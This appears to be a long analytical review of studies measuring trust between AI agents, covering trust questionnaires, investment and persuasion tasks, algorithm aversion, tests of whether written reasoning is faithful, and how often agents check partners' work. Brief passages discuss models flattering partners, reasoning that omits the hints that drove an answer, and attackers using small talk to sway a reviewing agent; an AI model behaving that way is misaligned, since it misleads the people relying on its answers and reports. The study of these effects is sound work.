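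Small talk made the models report more faith in their partner and change their answers more often, but it didn't make them invest more. System prompts alone raised investment the most and reported faith the least. These are averages, and the models differed. GPT-4o and Gemini accounted for most of the rise in faith, while DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed. At higher stakes, trust-building made DeepSeek invest less.

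Buyl and colleagues then ranked the 24 variants on each measure and compared the rankings. Measures of the same kind tended to produce similar rankings. The two persuasion tasks had a correlation of 0.88, and the three parts of the questionnaire had correlations between 0.34 and 0.64. The investment games were less consistent, with a correlation of only 0.18 between the lowest and highest stakes. Of the 21 correlations between measures of different kinds, 20 were negative. Most were close to zero, but the one between faith and the $1,000 games was −0.54.

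The researchers conclude that asking language models about their trust in each other may be deceptive. The results show that a high questionnaire score does not guarantee a high score on any other measure. The evidence for a negative relationship is weaker. With 24 variants, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.41 to be significant at the 5% level. Only two of the 21 correlations were, and about one would be expected by chance. The variants also overlap heavily, since the same five system prompts appear twice.

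These correlations also measure a different relationship from the one in the Harvard study. Glaeser and colleagues tested whether the students who professed more trust sent more money, while Buyl and colleagues tested whether the variants that raised professed trust the most also raised investment the most. Both measures could rise under every variant and the correlation could still be near zero. For example, all eight kinds of small talk raised faith, and they raised persuasion by 15.5 to 18.1 points. Those increases in persuasion are so close that their order may mean very little.

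The choice of games is another problem. One of the twelve is a plain request for money, and another is a dictator game, so both measure generosity. In two others, each player can invest in a joint project, and the players split the proceeds equally. One project multiplies the money by five, so an agent gets back $2.50 for each dollar it invests, whatever its partner does. A selfish agent with no trust should therefore invest everything. The other project doubles the money, so the agent gets back $1 for each dollar and has no selfish reason to invest or hold back. A third of the investment score therefore comes from games in which the agent doesn't need to trust anyone.

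The questionnaire's wording also has faults. One item begins "Am I not very predictable?" and then asks whether people can always be certain how the partner will act. The researchers count agreement as distrust, but an agent that found its partner predictable would agree with the second half. This could weaken the link between the predictability score and the other measures.

Buyl and colleagues also conclude that models don't trust a partner more simply because they know it is another AI, but this depends on the measure. It fits the persuasion results, where the bare system prompt about talking to another language model added only 1.2 points on the contentious questions. But the same prompt raised investment by 12.5 points in the $10 games and 11.7 in the $1,000 games, more than three of the four prompts describing a trusting relationship did.

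### Whether the answers were flattery

Buyl and colleagues suspect that the professed trust comes mainly from social cues and sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. This is plausible because the trustee itself asks whether the trustor feels secure "because you know I will never let you down". Saying no after three friendly exchanges would be rude, and people in this position often lie too.

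Politeness doesn't explain all the results, though. A model that was only being polite should also have called its partner dependable, yet no model's rating of its partner's dependability rose significantly, and Gemini's fell. DeepSeek was hardly more complimentary after small talk than before it, although small talk made it much easier to persuade. If flattery plays a part, its role depends on the model and the question.

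Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though it would be easy to do. A researcher could show the finished conversation to the same model and ask the questions on behalf of a third party, promising that the partner won't see the answers. If professed faith then drops back towards the control score, politeness was probably responsible. Including a charming partner who has broken a promise would also help, because an agent that rates this partner as highly as an honest one is responding to charm.

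### Whether persuasion measures trust

Holding the arguments fixed rules out the possibility that friendlier partners argued better, but a change of mind can have other causes. A model may be close to undecided on contentious questions, so almost any earlier conversation could change its answer. Small talk worked about as well without advice on building rapport as with it, which suggests that its style mattered little. None of the 24 variants was cold or hostile. Without a conversation that should reduce trust, the experiment can't separate the effect of a friendly conversation from the effect of any conversation.

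Some of the system prompts also come close to instructing the model to change its answer. The long-time collaborator prompt contains the line "You are open to persuasion", and the mentee prompt calls for humility and a desire to grow from the other's perspective. The mentee prompt had the largest effect on the contentious questions, 20.0 points alone and 25.4 with small talk. A model that changes its answer after such a prompt may just be following instructions. This objection doesn't apply to small talk without a system prompt, which still added about 17 points.

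A person shows trust when she accepts someone's word without being given a reason, but she can be persuaded by a good argument without trusting whoever made it. A more direct test of trust would replace the arguments in the persuasion tasks with a bare claim, such as "I looked this up and the answer is no", and vary whether the partner's earlier claims had been correct. It could also penalize wrong answers, since the agent loses nothing by changing its answer in the persuasion tasks.

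Persuasion is worth measuring in a pipeline, whatever testers call it. If three turns of small talk make a reviewing agent more likely to give in to the same argument, an attacker can exploit that, and testers may not be able to predict it from the agent's questionnaire answers.

### Rating experts and betting on algorithms

The second major comparison of what agents say with what they do examined trust in a source of advice. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) drew on research into algorithm aversion. People often prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate, and especially after they have seen it make a mistake.

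The main experiments, run in mid-2024, used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (GPT, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3). In the first study, the models rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as estimating air traffic and recommending music. Each model gave 100 sets of ratings and saw no information about how well the expert or the algorithm performed.

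Every model rated human experts higher than algorithms on average. The gap ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B, and it was larger on the tasks where people are also most averse to algorithms. The wording slightly favoured the humans, since it compared a "cardiologist" or a "pilot" with a plain "algorithm". When Bo and colleagues used "expert algorithm" instead, the gap shrank but remained. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" widened the gap.

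The second study used six of the tasks. The prompt listed ten past predictions by the human expert and ten by the algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and the model had to bet an imaginary $100 on which source would get the next prediction right. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The expert was more accurate in half of the prompts and the algorithm in the other half, so a model that always bet on the source with the better record would bet on each equally often.

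The models bet on the algorithm more often than on the human in all six tasks. When predicting student performance, they chose the algorithm 69.9% of the time. For heart disease, where the bias was weakest, they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time, the cardiologist 34.6%, and made no clear choice in the rest. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model was significantly better at spotting the stronger source when it was the algorithm than when it was the human. When Bo and colleagues replaced the human with a second algorithm, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the layout of the prompt doesn't explain the bias.

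Their regression makes the size of the bias easier to see. It gives a score *x* for each situation, which converts into the probability of betting on the stronger source:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

For a smaller model and a stronger human, *x* is −0.78, which gives a 31% probability that the model bets on the stronger of the two in a typical task. If the algorithm is stronger, *x* rises by 2.04 and this probability becomes 78%. When the human is stronger, the smaller models therefore usually bet on the algorithm, even though the human had been right about nine times out of ten and the algorithm had done no better than chance.

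### Whether the two studies really conflict

In the two studies, the bets came with a track record but the ratings did not, so the record, rather than the shift from speaking to acting, might have caused the reversal. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they followed the original human experiments instead of matching the two formats.

A sensible agent still couldn't have produced both results. Suppose it starts with more confidence in human experts, as the ratings imply, and then sees records in which the human does better half the time and the algorithm does better half the time, by the same margin. Because the records are balanced, its initial confidence should make it favour the human overall when it bets. The models favoured the algorithm, so whatever produced the ratings wasn't guiding the bets.

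The smaller models may have been unable to count correct predictions reliably. They had to reply with only a name, so they couldn't work out the count in writing, and a table of numbers may have primed them towards algorithms. If so, the bias is what a model falls back on when it can't interpret the evidence. A researcher could test this by also asking for ratings after showing the ten predictions, and for bets without showing them. Comparing all four combinations would separate the effect of seeing the predictions from the effect of betting.

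### The same test in January 2026

In an appendix, Bo and colleagues report repeating both studies in January 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. Much of the original pattern disappeared. The average gap in ratings was close to zero, and only GPT-5's gap, which favoured the algorithm, was significant. All six models now gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance, usually by a small margin.

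The bets changed even more. Converting both regressions into probabilities of choosing the stronger source in a typical task gives this comparison.

| Models | Human is stronger | Algorithm is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The remaining advantage for the algorithm was no longer quite significant (*p* = 0.06). The gap between ratings and bets had also reversed, with the newer models favouring algorithms more in their ratings.

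Despite this reversed gap, the ratings and bets are probably consistent. An agent that slightly prefers algorithms but follows the evidence when it has some would rate the algorithm higher, then bet on each source about half the time. The newer models did roughly this. When one source is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, a model that can compare their records has little opportunity to reveal a preference. Giving both sources seven correct predictions out of ten would test such models better, because the records would no longer favour either source.

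Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favourable writing about AI in the training data may explain the changes, though they didn't test either explanation. The newer results also have a drawback for anyone using models to simulate people, because the 2024 models reproduced people's stated aversion to algorithms and their successors largely don't.

### Reading an agent's reasons

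An agent's written reasoning is also a statement about trust, and researchers often use it to interpret a choice. Xie and colleagues used their agents' stated beliefs, desires and intentions to argue that the amounts the agents sent weren't random. For example, the analyst's cautious reasons fit the $5 it sent.

The reasons also changed with the game. GPT-4's characters wrote about believing "in the power of trust" when they could rely on a person, and about "calculated risks" when they faced a gamble with the same odds. A program that drew its amounts at random and attached a stock explanation wouldn't do this. The characters gave their reasons before the amount, so the reasons could have influenced it.

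Xie and colleagues give only a few examples, however, and picked them by hand. A stricter test would remove the amounts from all 53 replies and have readers guess them from the reasoning alone. Guesses much better than chance would show that the amounts match the reasoning. But they could match because the model was already inclined towards $5 and wrote a cautious paragraph to fit that amount.

Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the written reasons and *a* the amount. The model first draws the reasons and then the amount:

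$$c \sim P(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim P(a \mid x, c)$$

Reasons are called faithful when they reflect what determined the answer. The reasons have little effect on the answer if *a* would have nearly the same distribution whatever *c* contained.

Plenty of evidence shows that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that affected its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint researchers had planted in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an experimental method for finding such cases in ordinary use. In one case, the model's background knowledge overrode an explicit request from the user, and its reasoning didn't mention this. The paper also cites work showing that frontier models sometimes answer "Yes" to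 both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

Something similar could easily happen in a trust game. A model might send $5 because so many participants in published studies sent half their money, and write about faith in people because the character it is playing would talk that way. Choosing a round amount also requires no calculation, so the model may not need its written reasons to reach a decision, whereas it might need written working to solve a long arithmetic problem.

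### Changing the stated belief

A tester can check whether the reasons matter by editing them. Suppose an agent writes that it expects its partner to return about half of the tripled money. The tester changes "half" to "nothing" and has the model continue from the edited text. If the agent sends *s* dollars and expects a share *r* to come back, it expects to end with

$$10 + s(3r - 1)$$

If the recipient returns half of what it receives, each dollar sent earns 50 cents, but if it returns nothing, the dollar is lost. An agent that acts on its stated belief should therefore send less after the edit, and anything it still sends is a gift.

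Deciding the expected direction beforehand makes the test much more informative than looking for any change. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a strict version in which each intervention has a known target answer and succeeds only if the model switches to it. Controls are also necessary, because edited text may affect the model simply by being unusual. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change behaviour. The study needed a comparison with neutral filler text to isolate the effect of the content, which was modest.

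For the trust game, a reasonable set of edits would be:

1. Reword the belief without changing its meaning. The amount should stay about the same.
2. Replace the belief with neutral text of the same length, to measure the effect of tampering with the reasoning.
3. Change the expected return to nothing, a third, a half and two-thirds. The amount should rise with it, especially above a third, where sending starts to pay.
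4. Make the same changes in a dictator game that states clearly that no money can come back. Here a belief about what the partner would return should make no difference. If gifts fall as well, the edit has made the agent less generous or changed the general tone.

Some commercial models don't let users edit their reasoning. With these models, a tester can put the belief in the prompt instead. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* does this in one part, and also has models forecast their own moves against trustees with known strategies, which gives another statement to compare with behaviour.

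If the amount changes with the edited belief, the model can act on a belief of this kind. That doesn't show that the original belief produced the original amount, because a sentence planted in the text may have more influence than one the model wrote itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a complementary test that changes the situation instead of the reasoning. The tester writes a new prompt that changes the factor the model called decisive, then checks whether the choice changes as the reasoning implied. This test would suit Xie and colleagues' analyst, which said it was holding back because it lacked information about the other player. A tester could supply ten generous exchanges by that player and ask again. If the analyst still sends $5, lack of information probably wasn't what kept the original amount low.

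## Measuring trust between agents by how often they check

Politeness may raise an agent's score on a questionnaire, and generosity may lead it to send a stranger half its money, but neither gives it a reason to stop checking a partner's work. If each check brings a small loss and an unchecked error brings a larger one, an agent that checks less as its partner proves reliable is risking the larger loss to avoid the small, certain one.

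Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, make the theoretical case for counting checks. They object that money games treat trust and cooperation as the same thing, so researchers can't use them to test whether one leads to the other. They define trust as reduced monitoring and build it into a strategy for repeated games. The player starts by copying its partner's last move, which it must pay to learn. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin (three in most of their simulations), the player cooperates without checking, apart from spot checks in a quarter of the rounds. If a spot check reveals a defection, the player goes back to checking every round.

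Over 50 rounds with a loyal partner, this player makes about 3 + 47 × 0.25 ≈ 15 checks instead of 50. A partner can exploit this by cooperating until the checks become less frequent and then defecting. A spot check catches the defection after about four rounds on average. Perret and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most common one when each check reduced the player's payoff by a moderate amount, even when the population included such exploiters.

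People also check less when they have to pay for it. In *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014), 152 people played a trust game in fixed pairs for twelve rounds. When trustors could look up the trustee's choice for free, they looked every time. When looking cost money, they checked about half of the choices, mostly in the early rounds, and trusted no less often. Free checks therefore reveal little about trust. But these trustors had already committed their money when they checked, so the information could only help in later rounds. A calculating trustor would therefore check less as the end approached, whatever they thought of their partner.

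There is some evidence that people check automation less when they report trusting it more. *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) found this inverse relationship between trust and monitoring in people running a simulated industrial process.

### One game in the escape room

Chen used paid checks to measure trust between language models. Four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent has one arithmetic puzzle and knows only its own answer. For each of the other puzzles it sees a sealed record, which lists the agents who endorse the answer but hides the answer itself. Every agent starts with four coins and does one of three things each round:

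- It can pass.
- It can verify, which means paying a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solving it. If its answer matches the sealed one, its name joins the record. If not, a second record opens for that puzzle.
- It can volunteer a password, choosing one record for each part.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, and each keeps its remaining coins, but a wrong one kills the volunteer, and dead agents score nothing. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random.

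In this invented game, D has made a mistake. In round one, A verifies B's puzzle, while B and C verify A's. The answers all match, but nobody has volunteered, so the game eliminates an agent, in this case B. In round two, A verifies D's puzzle and gets a different answer. D's puzzle, the fourth, now has two recorded answers, one under D's name and one under A's. C passes, and the game eliminates D. In round three, C volunteers a password using A's version of the fourth part. C would have died using D's version, but instead escapes with three coins, and A escapes with two.

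Nobody tells the agents that D was wrong. They can only infer it from rival records or from the death of a volunteer.

An agent that checks spends a coin and also gives up its chance to volunteer that round. Suppose an agent in round one expects nobody else to volunteer. If it makes a check that settles all its doubts, it has a 75% chance of surviving with three coins, worth 2.25 coins on average. Volunteering immediately is worth four coins times the chance that the password is right, so it is the better choice when that chance is above about 56%. If the penalty for delay were milder, an agent with the same opinion of its teammates would have more reason to check.

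### The scripted partner and the memoryless baseline

A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D is a script that always has the fourth puzzle and gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule, so any check of the fourth puzzle is a check of D. A, B and C carry a running summary from one game to the next. In the memoryless baseline, they get the same prompt without the summary, so they have no record of D's answers in earlier games.

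Chen measures how many checks the three agents make per game and what share of those checks goes to D. Both measures use only games in which D was right, so that the agents face the same situation with and without a record. For Claude Opus 4.6, the subtraction is

$$\underbrace{1.33}_{\text{clean record}} - \underbrace{4.86}_{\text{no record}} = -3.53$$

That is a fall of 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer than half as many checks after a clean record (2.20) as it did with no record. GPT-5.4-mini made few checks even with no record (1.94), so without the baseline it would look more trusting than Sonnet.

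| Model | Checks, no record | Checks, clean record | Fall | Checks after D failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

Chen concludes that the four more capable models form trust, GPT-5.4-mini forms it weakly and Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't form it. However, GPT-5.4-mini's percentage fall in checking is closer to Sonnet's than to Flash's. The paper reports GPT-5.4-mini's fall as statistically significant in the main table but not significant in the appendix.

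The clean-record figures come from only five runs per model. Chen estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole runs, which is the right unit. But five runs allow only 126 distinct resamples, and intervals based on so few runs tend to be too narrow. The four large falls would probably remain under a better estimate of the uncertainty, but GPT-5.4-mini's might not.

### Whose work went unchecked

The number of checks covers the whole team, but the experiment varies only D's record. Multiplying that number by the share of checks that went to D gives a rough count for D alone.

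| Model | Checks of D: no record → clean record | Checks of A, B and C: no record → clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.18 → 0.16 | 3.68 → 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 → 0.53 | 4.05 → 1.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 2.60 → 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 → 0 | 2.56 → 0.63 |

Between 71% and 96% of the fall was in checks of A, B and C. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely checked D even when they had no information about it, so their checks of D could hardly fall. The agents tend to start with the first two puzzles and reach D's in the second or third round, so a team that escapes in round one never reaches D's puzzle.

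The fall is therefore better evidence of confidence in the team than of trust in D. Chen quotes an Opus agent that gives this kind of reason, citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escapes in one round. A tester could separate the two by replacing D with a newcomer after ten games. An agent that trusts particular partners should check the newcomer but still not the others. Shuffling the order of the puzzles would also help, since D's would no longer come last.

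### The culprit or the whole team

The responses to failure are more specific to D. After D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 gave D 48% of its checks, compared with 7% in the baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave D 28%, compared with 3%. D's share of checks stayed at about a quarter for Opus and Sonnet, and Chen concludes that they respond to a failure by checking everyone again.

That description fits Opus, which made 2.11 checks per game after the early failure and 1.33 with a clean record, but not Sonnet, whose figures were 2.19 and 2.20. On both of Chen's measures, Sonnet behaved as if the early failure hadn't happened.

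Opus and Sonnet singled D out when it failed in both of the first two games. D's share of checks rose to 53% for Opus and 57% for Sonnet. Opus checked D about one more time per game than when D had a clean record, and checked the others slightly less. When D failed in games four and five, after three good games, Opus spread its extra checks over the whole team. Opus therefore goes back to checking everyone after some patterns of failure but not others.

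Only the schedule with failures in games four and five tests broken trust. A failure in the first game comes before the agents have any reason to trust D, so it can only delay trust. After the later failures, average checks rose to 2.51 for Opus and 2.87 for Sonnet, well above their levels when D had a clean record.

People don't always single out the unreliable agent either. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. The results suggest participants didn't judge the two aids separately.

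### Recovery, and failures close together

As D went on giving right answers after a failure, the agents gradually checked less. With most models, though, checking didn't return to the clean-record level within the eleven games, whereas the agents needed only a few games to reduce their checking of a partner with no failures. Chen compares this to the human tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones. The agents were still more forgiving than the strategy in the simulations by Perret and colleagues, under which an agent never trusts a partner again after catching a defection.

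The timing of the failures mattered as well as the number. Sonnet gave D 57% of its checks after failures in games one and two, but 24% after failures in games one and five, the same share as with a clean record. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the agents' trust takes the form of a short story, which becomes "D is unreliable" after two failures in a row but not after two scattered ones.

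Chen also argues that an agent that merely counted evidence would not behave like this, since the number of failures is the same and the scattered ones are more recent. But counting does predict some difference. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable D is, and notices *f* failures in *n* games. The standard estimate of the chance that D fails next time is

$$\frac{f+1}{n+2}$$

The next table averages the estimated chance of failure over the games that Chen counts, and treats every run as eleven games long. Only the order of the rows can be compared, because an estimated chance of failure and a share of checks are different quantities.

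| Games in which D failed | Counting observer's average estimate | Opus: share of checks on D | Sonnet: share of checks on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 51% | 59% | 45% |
| 1 and 2 | 42% | 53% | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| 1 | 32% | 25% | 25% |
| None | 19% | 12% | 24% |

The observer and Opus put all six schedules in the same order. Two failures at the start can affect every later game, but a failure in game five can't affect games two to four, so the averages differ even for someone who only counts failures. Opus also gave D a smaller share after the adjacent failures in games four and five than after the scattered ones, which conflicts with a general rule that clustered failures cause more suspicion.

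Counting doesn't fully explain how the models checked. Sonnet reacted much less to the scattered failures than the observer would. By games nine to eleven, the observer's estimate is the same wherever the two failures fell, but in those games Opus gave D 55% of its checks if the failures came in games one and two and 39% if they came in games four and five. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse, staying suspicious for longer when D had built up a good record before failing. Each model had ten runs per schedule, so the finer differences may be noise.

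### Deaths from indecision

Chen's scores show how many coins the different habits cost in this game. With a reliable D, GPT-5.1 kept 3.80 of its four coins per agent per game, and Flash kept 0.86. GPT-5.1 had the best score under every schedule and Flash the worst, but the order of the other models changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 3.79 with a clean record to 1.92 after failures in the first two games, while Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

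Across all schedules with failures, 84% of GPT-5.1's agents survived, compared with 44% of Flash's. Combining these rates with Chen's breakdown of deaths by cause gives the risk per agent in each game. About 5% of GPT-5.1's agents and 0.6% of Flash's died from a wrong password, while about 11% and 56%, respectively, were eliminated at random because nobody had volunteered. Flash's caution protected its agents from wrong answers, but far more of them died from delay.

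This is partly built into the rules, since an agent that is verifying can't volunteer. Flash may also have had more reason to check than the other models. Chen switched off Flash's extended reasoning when it solved the puzzles it had paid to see, and any arithmetic error would have created a competing record and made a correct answer look doubtful.

### Rival explanations

Chen considers five other explanations for the fall in checking. One is that the agents had a habit of saving coins, which Chen's history requirement is meant to exclude. The agents' checking depended on D's record, so they weren't simply saving coins regardless of what happened. But they could have followed a slightly more complex rule, checking less after games in which everyone escaped and more after games in which someone died, without any view of D. D's failures make deaths more likely, so this rule would also produce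 more checking after a failure. It wouldn't lead an agent to concentrate its checks on D, so the models that did so are the best evidence against it.

Practice is harder to rule out, because a team can get better at escaping, for example by settling on who volunteers in round one. Chen points out that the puzzles are equally easy in every condition and that getting better at arithmetic wouldn't single out D, but neither point covers this kind of practice. The memoryless teams can't learn such a routine, so the baseline removes practice along with D's record. A better control would keep the summary but shuffle the agents' names and puzzles between games, so that the team gains experience but no individual gains a reputation.

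Comparing each model with its own baseline accounts for the possibility that some models are just more cautious than others. It doesn't establish whether to compare the drops in checking by number or by percentage, however, and the two measures give different results. Opus had the largest drop in the number of checks, while GPT-5.1 had the largest percentage drop.

Chen accepts that the agents may partly be doing Bayesian updating, revising an estimate of D's reliability, but replies that acting on such an estimate is trust in the behavioural sense. This reply is consistent with the definition, even though Opus matches the counting observer. The match does make Opus's behaviour look closer to record-keeping than to the attitude that philosophers call trust.

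### How much the summary contributes

The remaining explanation is that the agent stops checking because the summary works as an instruction to stop. Chen replies that trust based on history means noting a partner's record and acting on it. Chen adds that agents with the same prompt but no summary check far more, and concludes that the summary must carry information about reliability rather than a blanket instruction.

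The second part doesn't follow. The summary is the only difference between the two conditions, so a summary that contained the advice "skip the checks and volunteer in round one" would produce the same gap. The failure schedules are better evidence, because there the checking changed with D's record. Even so, the model first summarizes the games, then reads the summary and chooses. Sonnet may have ignored scattered failures because it judged them unimportant when deciding, or because the summary no longer mentioned them. Chen released the code and logs, but the paper doesn't include the instructions for writing the summary.

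Other experiments suggest that this step can matter. *S3Gym* (2026), a test of whether models can improve by learning from their own play, compared summaries with the raw history. Summaries raised the average score in a trust game, where a player can reduce experience to a rule about the opponent, and lowered it in Minesweeper, where exact positions matter. In their trust-game experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced real rounds with invented cooperative ones, and cooperation recovered less when they left more real rounds in.

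Evidence also suggests that the text doesn't determine the choice. Some of the stronger models that Liu and colleagues tested mentioned past defections in up to about 90% of their written reasoning but kept cooperating. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) presented the history of a prisoner's dilemma as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest change in cooperation was between 1 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model, and was significant only for GPT-5.2. For most models, this was much smaller than the effect of the persona's layout. However, all these versions described the same history, whereas a running summary may leave parts of it out.

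A tester could swap summaries between models to learn whether an agent's checking depends more on how it records events or on how it decides what to do. If Flash checked much less after reading a summary written by Opus, its constant checking would come largely from how it records events. If it checked as often as before, the cause would be how it decides. Another version of the test could list each partner's results without any advice, to show whether agents respond to the record or to their own earlier instructions.

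## Testing whether a pipeline relies on the right components

A reviewing agent that behaved exactly like people would share their faults. Keller and Rice's participants seem not to have judged their two automated aids separately, and a reviewer that copied them would check a careless coder's work no more often than a careful one's. A better standard for a working system is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a partner only as much as is justified by its record, the effort checking takes and the harm an error would do.

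By this standard, an agent can check too much or too little. Chen also argues that teams of agents need calibration more than maximum suspicion. Chen treats a fall in checking as a sign of trust, but although the fall shows that the agents adjusted to their partner, it doesn't show whether they adjusted by the right amount.

### When a check is worth its fee

Let *p* be the chance that a partner's work contains an error, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, and *c* the fee for a check. An agent that accepts the work unchecked loses *pL* on average. If a check finds and fixes every error, an agent that checks loses only the fee. It should therefore check when

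$$pL > c$$

With a fee of 1 and an error cost of 20, checking pays when *p* is above 5%. The agent has to estimate *p* from the partner's record. If it starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it has no idea how reliable the partner is, the counting formula from the escape-room game gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* straight successes. Checking therefore pays as long as

$$\frac{20}{n+2} > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n < 18$$

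An agent that stops after five straight successes stops too soon. It still has a one-in-seven chance of error, so it risks an average loss of 2.86 to save a fee of 1.

That verdict depends on the agent's prior. If an agent has good reason to start with the confidence that 13 successes would give it, it would be right to stop checking after five more. Before calling an agent miscalibrated, a tester should give it the partner's record or state the starting odds in the prompt. The quality of the check matters too. A check that catches only half of the errors saves half as much, so it is no longer worthwhile after eight successes instead of 18.

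The rule also ignores what the agent learns from a check. If errors are found only by checking, an agent that stops checking will never learn that its partner has got worse. After 18 successes the fee equals the expected loss, but a check is still worth about 0.05 extra on the next job alone, because a failure would show that the next job needs checking too. Occasional checks can therefore make sense even when the fee is higher than the expected loss on the job being checked.

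### Scenarios with a known best choice

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) extended this reasoning to decisions that affect later ones. They wrote 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check, help or replace a partner. The prompt includes every probability and cost, so a program can compute the best choice at each point.

In one scenario, an agent has three jobs, of types X, Y and X in that order. For each job, it can delegate to a partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type of job. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time at a type it is weak at. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12, and the backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change may alter how good the partner is at X.

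If the partner succeeds at the first job, its chance of succeeding at the third is 73.5%, even allowing for the software change. Delegating the third job then costs 3.18 on average, which is less than the backup costs. If the partner fails the first job, delegating the third costs 5.88 on average, so the backup is better. The result of the Y job doesn't change either figure.

Delegating the first job therefore has two advantages. It costs 0.68 less than the backup straight away, and the outcome helps the agent decide about the third job, which saves another 0.23 on average. In general, let *h* be everything the agent has seen so far, *a* an action, *c* the cost of the current step and *o* the feedback that follows. The expected total cost of an action, assuming the best choices afterwards, is

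$$Q_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[c_t \mid h,a] + \sum_o P(o \mid h,a)\,V_{t+1}(h,a,o), \qquad V_t(h) = \min_a Q_t(h,a)$$

The first term is the cost now, and the second is the cost of the remaining decisions, averaged over the feedback the agent might get. Regret is how much more an action costs than the best one:

$$g_t = Q_t(h,a) - V_t(h)$$

Delegating the first job gives an expected total of 6.63 and the backup gives 7.54, so choosing the backup has a regret of 0.91. To average over scenarios with different costs, Chu and Huang divide the regret by the gap between the worst and best actions. With only two actions, any mistake gets the maximum score, however small its regret.

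They tested seven models and also wrote 36 pairs of histories. The two histories in each pair differed in the partner's record or the rules, and the agent made one decision in each. The table shows how many pairs led a model to change or keep its choice as it should have, and in how many of those both choices were also the best available. The last column covers 32 scenarios in which the best first step was to buy no test.

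| Model | Scenarios with all three choices right | Right to change or keep (of 36) | Both choices best (of 36) | Bought an unneeded test (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 | 21 |
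| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 | 14 |

Sol's score shows that a current model can rely on partners almost perfectly when it knows the odds and the costs. Qwen came last partly because the software couldn't read some of its answers, and an unreadable answer ended the scenario. Haiku had the highest average regret.

### Reacting without choosing well

Sonnet reacted correctly in all 36 pairs but chose the best action both times in only 31. In one pair, the partner had worked under a default contract and either passed or failed a quality check. The best response was to keep that contract after a pass and switch to a more expensive performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet responded to the evidence but bought too much protection both times, choosing the performance contract after the pass and an even more protective one after the failure.

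The test of reactions is also fairly easy to pass. The best choice changed in 31 of the 36 pairs, so an agent that always changed its choice would score 31 out of 36 without reading the evidence.

The unneeded tests are harder to defend. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The result would lower later costs by only 0.046 on average, yet every model except Sol bought the test. In 17 other cases, no available test could lower later costs at all, because the best next step was the same whatever the result. Sonnet bought a test in 15 of those and Gemini in 12. (The archive scenario is a reminder to look at the size of a mistake as well as its frequency, since the test raised the expected total cost only from 10.01 to 10.26.)

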